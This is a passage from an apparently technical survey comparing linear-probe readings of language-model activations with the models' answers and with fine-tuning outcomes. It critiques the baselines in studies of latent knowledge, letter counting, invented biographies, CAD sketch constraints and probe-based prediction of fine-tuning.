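σ is an increasing function, so P(True) ranks answers exactly as the logit margin does. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change it. The 57% and 14% leads are therefore over a logit-margin baseline, and no single threshold can explain them. The comparison by Burns and colleagues also avoids this problem, because they had already calibrated the models' answers.

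A remaining weakness is that the P(True) prompt uses letters as labels, and letter labels reversed the margins of Qwen3-4B. P(True) cannot have been reversed throughout, since it beat the other external scores, but a prompt with "true" and "false" might have narrowed Gemma's gap.

The claim that a model's answer is "already in the logits" is strong only if it names the answer tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how much of the information in the hidden states survives the step to logits. In principle, nearly everything in the final hidden vector does. The output matrix has far more rows than columns, so the full set of logits normally determines that vector, and a linear probe on all the logits can match a linear probe on the vector. Comparing the logits of only two tokens discards the information in the others.

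The earlier evidence holds up best where a probe outperforms both the best available margin and a classifier on the answer text. *Inside-Out* meets the first condition for three models, subject to the doubt about its prompt, but does not settle whether the second holds. Studies that compare a probe only with the model's written answers meet neither condition.

### Multiple-choice questions

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, measure the gap on 11 sets of questions. At the last token of the prompt, they train one linear probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The knowledge-prediction gap is the disagreement between the first probe and the model's choice. This table shows the models' accuracy and the first probe's lead in percentage points:

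| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's lead | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | 0.2 | 54.7% | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | 0.2 |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 47.8% | 2.5 | 32.6% | 4.1 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 58.8% | 21.3 | 56.7% | 19.6 |
| BBQ, stereotypes about age | 83.2% | 9.3 | 59.9% | 29.3 |

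The gap nearly vanishes on most tests of factual knowledge, the obvious place to look for hidden facts. It is largest where the probe could learn a convention of the test. About half the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the right answer. Across the two BBQ sets, Llama chooses that option only 13–27% of the time, while the probes choose it 38–51% of the time. A probe can learn from its labels that "undetermined" is often right, so its higher rate need not reflect knowledge that the model failed to express. TruthfulQA may have similar regularities in how its true and false options are written, which a classifier trained on the options' text could test. Fitting one offset per option would show how much of the gap is due to miscalibration.

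Park and colleagues also find that the two probes' weights point in increasingly different directions in later layers, and that the difference is larger on benchmarks with larger gaps. The first probe is trained on the right answers and the second on the model's answers, so their weights should differ more when the model is wrong more often. This difference in direction is therefore weak evidence for a separate mechanism.

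Their repair, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to an activation h that satisfies

W(pred) · h′ + b(pred) = W(know) · h + b(know),

where h′ is the edited activation and W and b are the two probes' weights and constants. The edit gives the prediction probe the scores that the knowledge probe had. On TruthfulQA, its best setting raises Llama from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's own 76.3%. It takes Qwen only from 58.8% to 64.1%, against a probe accuracy of 80.1%. This demonstrates that later layers respond to the edited direction, but the edit also carries over whatever the knowledge probe learned from its labels. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA in its own words, accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

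The GSM8K results again show how much written reasoning can matter. Qwen scores 91.6% when it writes free-form answers to such problems, while the probe scores 50.3% on the multiple-choice version.

### Letter counts that fade before the answer

In the letter-counting results discussed earlier, probes were above 80% accurate in most layers, while the models' answers were near the 33% expected from guessing. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the probes' data include words that lack the letter and the models' test does not. Datta and colleagues also probed the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. In Qwen 2.5 3B, probe accuracy there was consistently below 80%, lower than at the end of the word. Some of the information is lost on the way to that position, though most of it seems to arrive.

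The models fail in different ways. Qwen 2.5 3B answers "1" to nearly everything, which could be miscalibration. Llama 3.2 3B spreads its answers almost evenly over the counts, whatever the word, so a constant offset favouring one answer cannot explain its failure. Ranking words by the margin between the scores for "2" and "1" would show whether either model's output scores contain the count.

Datta and colleagues attribute the failure to late layers that suppress the right answer. They used the logit lens to track how far the probability of the model's wrong answer exceeded that of the right one. In Qwen, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points on average, and in the last layer attention added about 9 points and the MLP about 8. In Llama, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of a 7.5-point increase.

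These figures are hard to interpret because they come from about 100 questions that the model got wrong. On those questions, the wrong token must be more probable than the correct one by the final layer. The lens usually gives every count a low probability in early layers, so the gap between the two tokens has to grow in later layers, even if no component suppresses anything. The same measurement on correctly answered questions would provide a comparison.

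An experiment by Datta and colleagues gives the suppression account some independent support. They copied activations from prompts on which the model favoured the right count into prompts with a different word or letter. Copying the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer moved the scores away from the right count, by about 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts. The effect is modest, and it would still take a fine-tuning run to show that weakening such components leads the model to give the right count.

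### Naming the capability that a query needs

*Structured but Silent* reports one of the largest gaps between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. It sorts queries into eight classes by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing such as arithmetic, and whether they ask for a change in the world, such as a booking. The researchers trained probes on 1,600 labelled queries and tested them on 920 others. They also gave each model the definitions and four worked examples and asked it to classify the same 920 queries.

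| All three labels correct | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 68.0% | 59.7% | 69.5% | 54.4% |
| Best text-only classifier | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Probe on activations | 94.0% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

The best text-only classifier uses short sequences of words and letters and has no access to any of the four models, yet it beats Gemma's answers by 16.5 points and Mistral's by 31.6. Most of the gap between probe and answer therefore comes from what a classifier can learn from 1,600 labelled queries. The labels also follow rules that a model could reasonably misapply. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user wants to book one.

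The probes' remaining lead of 6.5 to 8.8 points is better evidence that the activations contain more than surface cues. A second test also supports this, using 220 queries with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gives the number asked for. The probes got all three labels right on 58–62% of these queries, and the text-only classifiers did so on 36–39%.

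The study compares the probes with the models' written answers, not their logit margins, so it does not show where the answer is lost. Fine-tuning each model on the same 1,600 queries would give it the same training data as the probes. But if a model then reached 86%, that would not show that it had the capability beforehand, because a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences also reaches 86% when trained on the same labels.

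## Whether linearly readable facts are the ones fine-tuning can build on

A gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of a model's answers does not show whether training can close it. Two studies of factual knowledge measure both how well a probe can read the facts and what happens after fine-tuning. One trains small models on text about invented people, so the researchers know exactly what the models have read. The other teaches released models new facts that depend on old ones.

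### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. The place of work is the employer's headquarters, but everything else is random, so the facts can't be guessed from the name. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the facts always come in the same order, and the name appears only at the start.

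They trained a transformer with 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies, going through them 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had read the test people's biographies in pretraining but had never seen a question about them.

After pretraining, the model could continue a biography with the first token of the right fact over 99% of the time. But after fine-tuning, it correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the half of the people left out of fine-tuning. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name in the biographies. More training did not help. Full fine-tuning gave near-perfect answers about the people in the fine-tuning set but not about the others, and a model more than five times as large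 failed in the same way after 1,350 training passes.

Allen-Zhu and Li then pretrained the model on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, and accuracy on the other half rose to 96.6%. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model read about each person roughly as often as before.

| Biographies of each person | Probe for birth city, before any fact | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
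|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 44.6% | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 58.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 100% | 96.6% |

The probe column covers only the first token of the birth city, where guessing scores 2.5%, and the last column covers all six facts, but the two mostly rise together. The second row is the exception because one person in six has a biography that opens with the birth city. A probe that gets those people right and guesses the rest would score about 19%.

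### Reciting a fact and retrieving it by name

When the model predicts Anya Briar Forger's employer in the basic version, it has already read her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, or over 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so those two facts identify almost everybody. The model can therefore predict the employer without linking it to the name. A question supplies only the name, so a link between the employer and the other facts doesn't help the model answer it.

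Allen-Zhu and Li used two kinds of probe to check this explanation. For position-based probing, they fed the model a biography, took the last layer's activation just before each of the six facts, and trained linear classifiers to predict all six facts from each position. With the basic biographies, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, at the earlier positions. Its accuracy rose to 99.5% at the position just before the employer. With five varied biographies per person, it was right 99.9% of the time before the text stated any fact.

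Query-based probing trains a linear classifier on the model's last activation when the input is only a person's name. Across the different pretraining sets, the probe's accuracy closely tracked accuracy after fine-tuning. For example, the model trained on the basic biographies can state a person's employer when prompted with the rest of the biography, but the employer is not decodable from the name alone, and fine-tuning on questions does not enable the model to answer with it. Decodability from the name predicted the result of fine-tuning much better than the ability to recite the biography did.

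The experiment's design also satisfies the controls from earlier sections. The facts are random, so neither a classifier that reads the spelling of the name nor a probe on an untrained network could beat guessing on new people. Anything a probe decodes about those people must therefore come from pretraining.

However, the probes do more than read activations, because Allen-Zhu and Li train a low-rank correction to the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) along with the classifier. For the name-only probe, the correction has rank 16, or about 816,000 trainable parameters. Most of their fine-tuning runs use LoRA to adjust the embeddings and some attention matrices. The name-only probe is therefore close to a small fine-tuning run that ends in a classifier instead of a written answer, so its agreement with the fine-tuning results is less surprising. The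 correction also strengthens the negative result, because even with it the probes could not get the employer from the name in the basic version.

Fine-tuning also unlocked only a modest capability. A model trained on varied biographies could probably complete "Anya Briar Forger worked for" before any fine-tuning, since some of those biographies put the employer right after the name. If so, the fine-tuning questions mainly taught it a new format.

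Whether a model links a fact to a person's name depends partly on text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, and kept a single shuffled biography for everyone in the original group. They fine-tuned only on questions about celebrities. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about its members was unchanged, and the probes also improved. In a similar experiment with more natural biographies, adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrities did not have this effect. The sentences that state a fact in the corpus are therefore not enough to predict whether a fine-tuned model will be able to answer questions about it.

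The type of text also matters when models learn facts in later training. *Physics of Language Models* varies wording and order, while *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) compares plain narrative text with text that only implies the association between two things. Facts learned from the implicit text generalised better. Generalisation from plain narrative also improved when some parameters were reset to make the model forget which words had merely occurred together.

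### From Paris to Europe to crab

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, use released models to test whether a fact's linear readability before fine-tuning is linked to generalisation after it. They call a fact active if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but cannot generalise from it in a given task.

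One relation maps places to continents, such as Paris to Europe and Tokyo to Asia. Mehri and Schütze replace each continent with a random animal, say crab for Europe and zebra for Asia, and fine-tune the model on the new pairs for some of the places. The prompts describe a novel in which each place has an animal emblem, and they never mention continents. Mehri and Schütze then ask the model for the emblem of a place they left out, such as Munich. The fine-tuning data contain nothing about Munich, so a model that reliably gives the right animals for such places must rely on what it already encodes about them, or on the names themselves.

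Mehri and Schütze update all of each model's weights and show it each fact 80 times, 20 in each of four wordings. They keep a fifth wording for the test. Every model learned its training subjects perfectly. Their Generalization score is the share of held-out subjects for which the model ranks the right label above the relation's other labels, averaged so that each answer counts equally.

Before any fine-tuning, they measure how linearly readable the original relation is. They take the activation at the subject's last token, for example "Paris" in "Paris is located in", and reduce it to 16 numbers:

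zₖ = vₖ·(h − μ) / σₖ, for k = 1, …, 16.

Here h is the activation, μ is the mean activation, vₖ is the direction with the k-th greatest variance (a principal component), and σₖ is the standard deviation along it. A linear probe then predicts the continent from these 16 numbers.

Mehri and Schütze evaluate the probe by nested cross-validation, using only the fine-tuning subjects. They split the subjects into ten parts and test on each part in turn. Each time, they choose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the other nine parts and then train the probe on all nine, so the test subjects affect neither step. They then subtract the accuracy of always giving the most common answer from the probe's accuracy on the test subjects.

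This probe has little capacity to memorise. By Cover's formula, an affine classifier with 16 inputs can fit every yes-no labelling of at most 17 points, but each relation has at least 25 fine-tuning subjects. Mehri and Schütze also fixed the number of components and the weight penalty in advance, so they could not have tuned either to improve the result.

The researchers tested 70 relations on 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. One relation maps 250 towns to five bands of latitude, much like the question about towns north of Paris. For each model, they computed the correlation across the 70 relations between a property of the pretrained model and its generalisation after fine-tuning.

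| Predictor of generalisation | Correlation (r), lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Recall is the pretrained model's accuracy on the original relation when choosing among that relation's answers. The other three controls are the number of answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects, and how often the subjects occur in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. A controlled correlation is the correlation that remains after a regression removes the part of each variable that the controls predict.

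The choice of labels made almost no difference. On the smallest model, Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiments with labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and events, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Randomly reassigning the animals to answers hardly changed it either. So the result does not depend on a chance association between an answer and its label, such as Europe and crabs.

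### Errors that follow the probe

Mehri and Schütze compared 37,571 errors by fine-tuned models with possible explanations for them. They first translated each wrong answer back, so "zebra" for Munich became "Asia", and then checked which explanations predicted the same answer. These included the probe's three highest-ranked answers for that subject, the pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers, and the majority answer among the five training subjects with the most similar activations. If several explanations matched, credit for the error was divided among them.

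The probe's top answers were credited with matching 21.5% of the errors, and the pretrained model's with matching 11.5%. Some matches are coincidences, because a fine-tuned model may favour certain labels whatever the subject. The researchers estimated this effect by shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors, which preserves how often each label appears but breaks its link to the subject. The probe's share fell to 8.8% and the pretrained model's to 7.3%. After subtracting these coincidental matches, the probe accounts for 12.7 percentage points of the errors, about three times the pretrained model's 4.2.

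This rules out some explanations of the main correlation. If relations differed only in overall difficulty, the probe and the fine-tuned model might do badly on the same relations, but that would not explain why they give the same wrong answer for the same subject. Still, the probe's top answers do not match the fine-tuned model's answer in nearly four fifths of the errors, so the probe is a rough guide to the fine-tuned model's answer about a particular place.

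### Two measurements of the same separability

The probe and the fine-tuned model solve nearly the same problem. Both learn from labelled examples of the same subjects, and both must sort them into the same groups, since changing a label from "Europe" to "crab" doesn't change which places belong together. Almost any classification method will place Munich correctly if the activations of European and Asian places form well-separated clusters, but will do poorly if the clusters overlap. A high correlation could therefore simply mean that the same groupings are easy to learn by either method.

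The theory of lazy training makes this objection more precise. If fine-tuning moves the weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output f for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

If the gradient ∇f keeps its starting value throughout training, fine-tuning amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that in this regime, a linear probe on the final layer and the trained network reach the same test accuracy. This equality no longer holds once training changes the features. Mehri and Schütze use a small learning rate, at most 10⁻⁵, but did not measure how far the features moved. If the features moved little, the probe and the fine-tuned model are closely related.

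A similar dependence appears in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026). After fine-tuning on synthetic data about some subjects, the model in that study can infer attributes of other subjects from examples in the prompt. The paper attributes this to a structure shared by all the subject–attribute pairs. Any learner needs shared structure to generalise from some subjects to others, so such structure must raise both the probe's score and the fine-tuned model's.

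The error analysis does not resolve this objection, because two classifiers trained on the same examples would also tend to make the same mistakes. For that analysis, Mehri and Schütze refit the probe on all the fine-tuning subjects. If those subjects include few places like Istanbul, both the probe and the fine-tuned model may put it in Asia. A better test would fit the probe on different subjects from those used in fine-tuning. If the errors still matched, the match would reflect the pretrained activations rather than the shared sample.

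The controls also don't measure how much the names alone reveal about the answers. Mehri and Schütze dropped two relations about spelling, but a company's name can still hint at where its headquarters are. A classifier trained on the letters of the names would measure this effect. They did not probe an untrained network or run a control with arbitrary labels, though the lack of arbitrary labels matters less because every test subject is new to the probe.

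Recall may also score lower than it should because it comes from a single prompt with no adjustment, while the fine-tuned model and the probe both learn from labelled subjects. A constant bias towards one answer, like Qwen's YES in the logic task, would lower recall. Fitting one offset per answer on the fine-tuning subjects would make the comparison fairer. The prompt's wording may also matter, since *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) warns that testing a fact in a single task format may give only a partial view of what a model encodes.

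The correlation also doesn't show that linear form is what matters. The score uses only the 16 directions of greatest variance, so a relation scores well only if it strongly shapes the activations. A relation that is perfectly linear along weaker directions could still score low. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* draws a related distinction for image models, between representations that the decoded quantities dominate and those in which these quantities are a small linear part of a much larger curved structure. Mehri and Schütze's score depends on both dominance and linearity, and either might be what helps fine-tuning.

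The probe still predicts how the model will do on subjects the probe never saw, before anyone has fine-tuned the model, and it does so better than recall does. This is strong evidence that the probe can forecast which groupings a model will learn easily, but weaker evidence that linear readability causes generalisation. Allen-Zhu and Li come closer to showing causation, because they changed the pretraining text and saw both readability and the success of fine-tuning change, though the text could have affected each separately.

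In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt propose that models learn to draw implications from facts during pretraining, when they encounter an implication of a fact they already know. This explanation does not depend on linearity. If it is right, the order in which a fact and its implication appear in training should matter, and Feng and colleagues found this effect in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On this account, a readable fact may still be of little use if the model never learned to draw implications from facts of that kind.

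### Frequency, variety and linear structure

How often a fact appears in the pretraining text could also explain part of the correlation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet, occur together in training sequences. They then tested whether a single linear map per relation can stand in for the model's own computation:

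o ≈ W·s + b,

where s is the activation at the subject in a middle layer and o the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. They do not train W on right answers. They compute it from the model's derivatives, averaged over eight examples, and scale it by one number per relation.

The map can be tested by using it to edit activations, for example changing the one for Miles Davis so that the model says he plays the guitar. The share of successful edits, called causality, measures whether the model uses the information, not just whether it can be decoded. Across relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer occur together, at 0.66 with how often the subject occurs and at 0.59 with how often the answer does. On average, causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000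 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held regardless of how late in pretraining a relation reached the threshold.

Mehri and Schütze control for how often the subject occurs but not for how often subject and answer occur together, which had the stronger correlation in the work of Merullo and colleagues. They also use subject counts from one corpus as a proxy for the training data of eleven different models. Frequency may therefore explain more of their result than the controls suggest. But frequency need not be a rival explanation. If frequent mention makes a relation linear, and linearity helps fine-tuning, then controlling for frequency also removes part of the effect under study.

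Repetition alone evidently does not make a fact extractable. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their largest model on each basic biography 1,350 times, and fine-tuning still could not extract the facts. In ordinary text, a fact that many documents mention also appears in many wordings, so Merullo and colleagues' counts probably measure variety as well as repetition.

The thresholds also apply only to this kind of linear map. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, whose training corpus is public, and defined rare entities as those that occur in the corpus exactly once. It reports that rare facts are 84% separable in the activations, while the models express 54%. For the 7B model, linear probes scored 80–83% on material from the training corpus and 61–64% on later events. This gap suggests that the probes do not supply most of the knowledge. The gap is probably exaggerated, though, because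 the questions about later events were limited to ones that all the tested models had repeatedly failed.

### Building on a fact and unlocking it

Mehri and Schütze define both inert and active facts as ones the model can recall, so their experiment mainly tests which expressed knowledge a model can build on. Latent capability instead concerns knowledge that the model does not express, such as the hidden factual knowledge that probes find in some released models.

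Fine-tuning might fail to build on a fact and still be able to reveal facts that a model leaves unsaid. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-7B, given worked examples, names a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits that use a linear map of this relation succeed only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation appear together in the training data only about 21 times on average. Because the model expresses this relation but a linear map describes it poorly, it would be a natural candidate for a relation that fine-tuning can't build on. Since the model already expresses it, such a failure wouldn't show whether fine-tuning can reveal what a model leaves unsaid.

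The relations that are informative about latent capability have high readability and low recall. Mehri and Schütze chose their 70 relations by number of subjects and by tokenisation, not by recall, so some may fit this description. Controlling for recall does not isolate them, because the regression fits one trend to all the relations, and that trend can hold overall while failing among these few. Analysing the relations with near-chance recall separately, after fitting an offset for each answer, would test the criterion much more directly. If a model that could not recall the relation still gave Munich the crab, it would be using knowledge that it could not express before.

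Merullo and colleagues report that, at an intermediate checkpoint, 65% of edits succeeded for the relation between foods and their countries, while the model's accuracy with worked examples was only 42%. Such gaps consistently closed as pretraining continued. But further pretraining also showed the model more text about food, so it may have taught the model the missing facts rather than helped it use facts it already had. Fine-tuning that checkpoint on some of the foods and testing it on the rest would help distinguish these explanations.

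## Whether decodable variables predict skill after fine-tuning

A model can know that Munich is in Europe only if its training text contained some evidence of it. But when a task tests a skill, the prompt often contains everything needed to work out the answer. For example, the coordinates of two lines determine whether they are parallel. A probe may learn that calculation from its labels, and a model may learn it during fine-tuning. A test of latent skill therefore has to measure how well a learner with no access to the model performs after training on the same labels.

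### Relations between shapes in engineering sketches

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, run such a test on sketches from computer-aided design (CAD). In CAD software, a designer draws lines, circles and points and adds constraints, for example that two lines must stay parallel. Liang and colleagues took sketches from a public collection and wrote each one out as text that lists the shapes and their numbers but not the constraints. They gave the text to eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and trained two linear probes on each model's activations:

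- The pair probe receives the activations of two shapes, each averaged over the tokens that describe it. It predicts which of seven constraints connects the shapes, or that none does.
- The whole-sketch probe receives the average over all the shapes. It predicts whether the sketch has too few constraints to fix its geometry, exactly enough, or too many.

The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 values of all classes so that each class counts equally. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of the probe's recall (the share of the class's examples that it finds) and precision (the share of its predictions of that class that are correct). Two of the baselines, a linear classifier and gradient-boosted trees, use only the numbers in the sketch as input. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees and can learn nonlinear rules.

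| Macro-F1 | Pair relation | Whole-sketch status |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, untrained weights | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear probe, pretrained weights | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

The whole-sketch probe scores about 0.73 on the pretrained model, well above guessing, and 0.68 to 0.69 on networks with untrained weights. If guessing were the only baseline, the skill would count as latent even in the untrained networks. Pretraining adds 0.04 to 0.05 to the whole-sketch score and 0.17 to 0.22 to the pair score. Both gains may be slightly overstated, because Liang and colleagues compare the networks at the layer where the pretrained model's pair probe does best.

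Part of the pair score comes from the order in which the text lists the shapes. Shuffling the list lowered the pretrained models' scores by 0.107 to 0.129, but their shuffled scores were still 0.059 to 0.100 higher than the untrained networks' scores on the original order.

The trees reach 0.697 on pairs without using a language model, about the same as the probes on pretrained activations. With up to 15,000 pairs per class, a learner can get the relation from the numbers alone, so a high probe score doesn't show that the models had computed it. Pretraining clearly contributes a representation that a linear probe can read.

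### From 0.7 in the probe to 0.03 in the answer

Liang and colleagues then had each model complete a line stating the constraint between two shapes, and took the label whose first token had the highest score as its answer. On the same 2,000 pairs per model, the probes scored 0.683 to 0.725 and the models' answers scored 0.028 to 0.344.

Mistral 7B had the lowest macro-F1, 0.028, and answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. A model that always gave the same answer would get the same score. With eight equally common classes, it would be right 12.5% of the time, with an F1 of 0.222 on one class and zero on the other seven. Qwen 3.5 9B scored highest, at 0.344.

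A fixed preference for some labels explains only part of the gap. Liang and colleagues estimated each model's preferences from ten prompts without geometry and corrected for them. Scores rose to between 0.142 and 0.380, still 0.345 to 0.562 below the probes. Four worked examples raised Qwen 2.5 3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138. By contrast, one threshold closed most of the gap in the earlier logic task. But preferences on prompts without geometry may differ from preferences on real sketches, so fitting one offset per label on labelled pairs would be a stronger test.

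The models also had a disadvantage unrelated to geometry. The labels record which constraints designers added, and designers can leave parallel lines unconstrained. A probe can learn the designers' habits from its labels, while a model that has to answer without examples can only guess them.

### Repairing the probe and failing to steer the model

Two interventions test whether the activations have any influence. The first, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another, as Datta and colleagues did for letter counts. In three models, Liang and colleagues added noise to the input vectors of one shape in each pair. They kept the pairs for which this changed the probe's prediction, 127 to 147 per model, and then put the shape's original activation back at one layer at a time. This restored the original prediction in 75–84% of cases at layer 4, but in only 44–58%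 at the layer the probe reads, probably because attention had already carried the noise to the other shape.

This experiment measures the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer, so it shows where the probe gets its information but not whether the model uses the relation.

The steering experiment does measure the model's answer. The researchers subtracted the average activation for unconstrained pairs from the average for parallel pairs, then added a multiple of the difference to the activations of unconstrained pairs. With the largest multiple, at most 7.0% of answers changed to "Parallel", compared with up to 8.2% for random directions of the same length. The same method never produced the intended answer about whole sketches.

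The failure probably has a different cause in each model. At layer 4, the largest shift changed 88% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to some other label but only 5% of Qwen 2.5 3B's. The shift may have been too weak in Qwen. It was strong enough in Llama, so probably either the average difference was the wrong direction or no single direction works for every pair.

### What 400 labels can teach

Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models with LoRA on 400 labelled pairs, 50 per class. They trained frozen probes and boosted trees on the same pairs and tested all the methods on 2,000 other pairs. They gave one set of trees the raw geometric features and the other set the numbers as they appear in the prompt.

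| Macro-F1 | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers before fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| Trees on the numbers in the prompt | 0.446 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| Trees on raw geometric features | 0.484 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.624 |
| Model's answers after LoRA | 0.637 | 0.680 | 0.699 |

The trees, which were trained only on the labelled examples, reach 0.475 to 0.484. That covers 61–72% of the rise from the original answers to the fine-tuned ones. The examples were therefore enough to teach much of the task from scratch, and only the remaining 0.15 to 0.22 is evidence that the models contributed something beyond them. Comparing only the first and last rows would overstate the evidence that LoRA unlocked a hidden skill.

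Most of that remainder was available before fine-tuning. The frozen probes beat the better trees by 0.13 to 0.15, and LoRA adds only another 0.03 to 0.08. Most likely, pretraining supplied features that make the relations easy to learn, and the labels taught the models how those features correspond to constraint names. As Liang and colleagues point out, LoRA can also change the features themselves. With rank 16 in every linear layer, it has about 42 million trainable parameters in Llama, which is more than enough to do so.

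The estimate of the models' own contribution depends on how good the decision trees are. A decision tree splits on one number at a time, so it has difficulty detecting that two lines have equal slopes. A classifier given angles and distances instead of coordinates would probably learn "parallel" from a handful of examples, and less of the models' performance could then be attributed to pretraining. Training probes on the untrained networks with the same 400 labels would also help show whether the architecture accounts for some of the difference.

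Fine-tuning the models on whole-sketch status would test the criterion more sharply than fine-tuning them on pairs, because pretraining contributed little to the decodability of whole-sketch status. If decodability from pretrained activations is useful only where pretraining produced it, pretrained models should have little advantage over other learners on this task.

### Three probe scores and 25 models

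The CAD study fine-tuned only three models, too few to show whether the more decodable ones improve more. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) had already made that comparison with 25 models in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*. They started from five encoders, models like BERT that turn text into vectors but do not write replies, and made damaged copies of four by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text for up to 6,000 steps.

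The probes did not test the tasks used in fine-tuning. They tested seven linguistic properties, such as tense, the number of the subject and whether two neighbouring words had swapped places. With 12 layers per model, this gave 84 probe scores. For each of six language tasks, such as detecting paraphrases, Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's fine-tuned accuracy from its probe scores. They compared its error with that of a regression on random numbers:

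reduction = 1 − (error using probe scores) / (error using random numbers).

With the best three of the 84 scores, the reduction ranged from 42% for judging whether one sentence implies another to 81% for judging whether a passage answers a question. Probing took 0.7 hours on a GPU and 1.3 hours on a CPU, while fine-tuning took about 30 hours on GPUs.

These reductions exaggerate how well probes predict. For each task, Zhu and colleagues searched all 95,284 ways to choose three scores from 84. With only 25 models, some combinations will fit well by luck. The random-number baseline had no such search, so a fair comparison would generate 84 columns of random numbers and pick the best three.

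They also report results without a search, using all 12 layers of one linguistic property. The reduction in error averaged 38–43% across the six tasks, but the baseline is very weak. If the features are normally distributed, a regression on 12 random features fitted to 20 models (the training share in five-fold cross-validation) has an expected error about 1.7 times that of guessing the average score. A 42% reduction would only bring the error down to about that of guessing the average. The probes did clearly better on some tasks, with tense reaching 76% for detecting duplicate questions, but on the implication task the reduction was 6% or less for six of the seven properties.

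The damaged copies may also make prediction easier. Training on scrambled text harms the features that both probes and fine-tuning rely on, so the probes may predict skill partly by measuring how damaged a model is.

### Which feature fine-tuning adopts

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) compares features within one model instead of comparing models. It examines what happens when the training data fit two rules, one right and one wrong.

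English allows "ever" after "no student" but not after "a student". If every grammatical sentence in the training set contains a negative word, a model could learn the real rule or just look for "no" and "not". A sentence such as "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" separates the two, because it contains "not" but is ungrammatical. Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs of a target feature and a spurious feature. For each pair, they varied the share of separating examples in a training set of about 2,000 sentences and recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned model got nearly everything right.

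They measured how easily a model learns each feature by its description length, the online codelength of Voita and Titov, and compared the two features by the ratio

relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t),

where MDL stands for description length. A high ratio means that the target feature is easier to learn than the spurious one. Across the 20 pairs, a higher ratio went with a smaller share of separating examples. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target feature was the easier one, the T5 model learned the right rule even from data with no separating examples.

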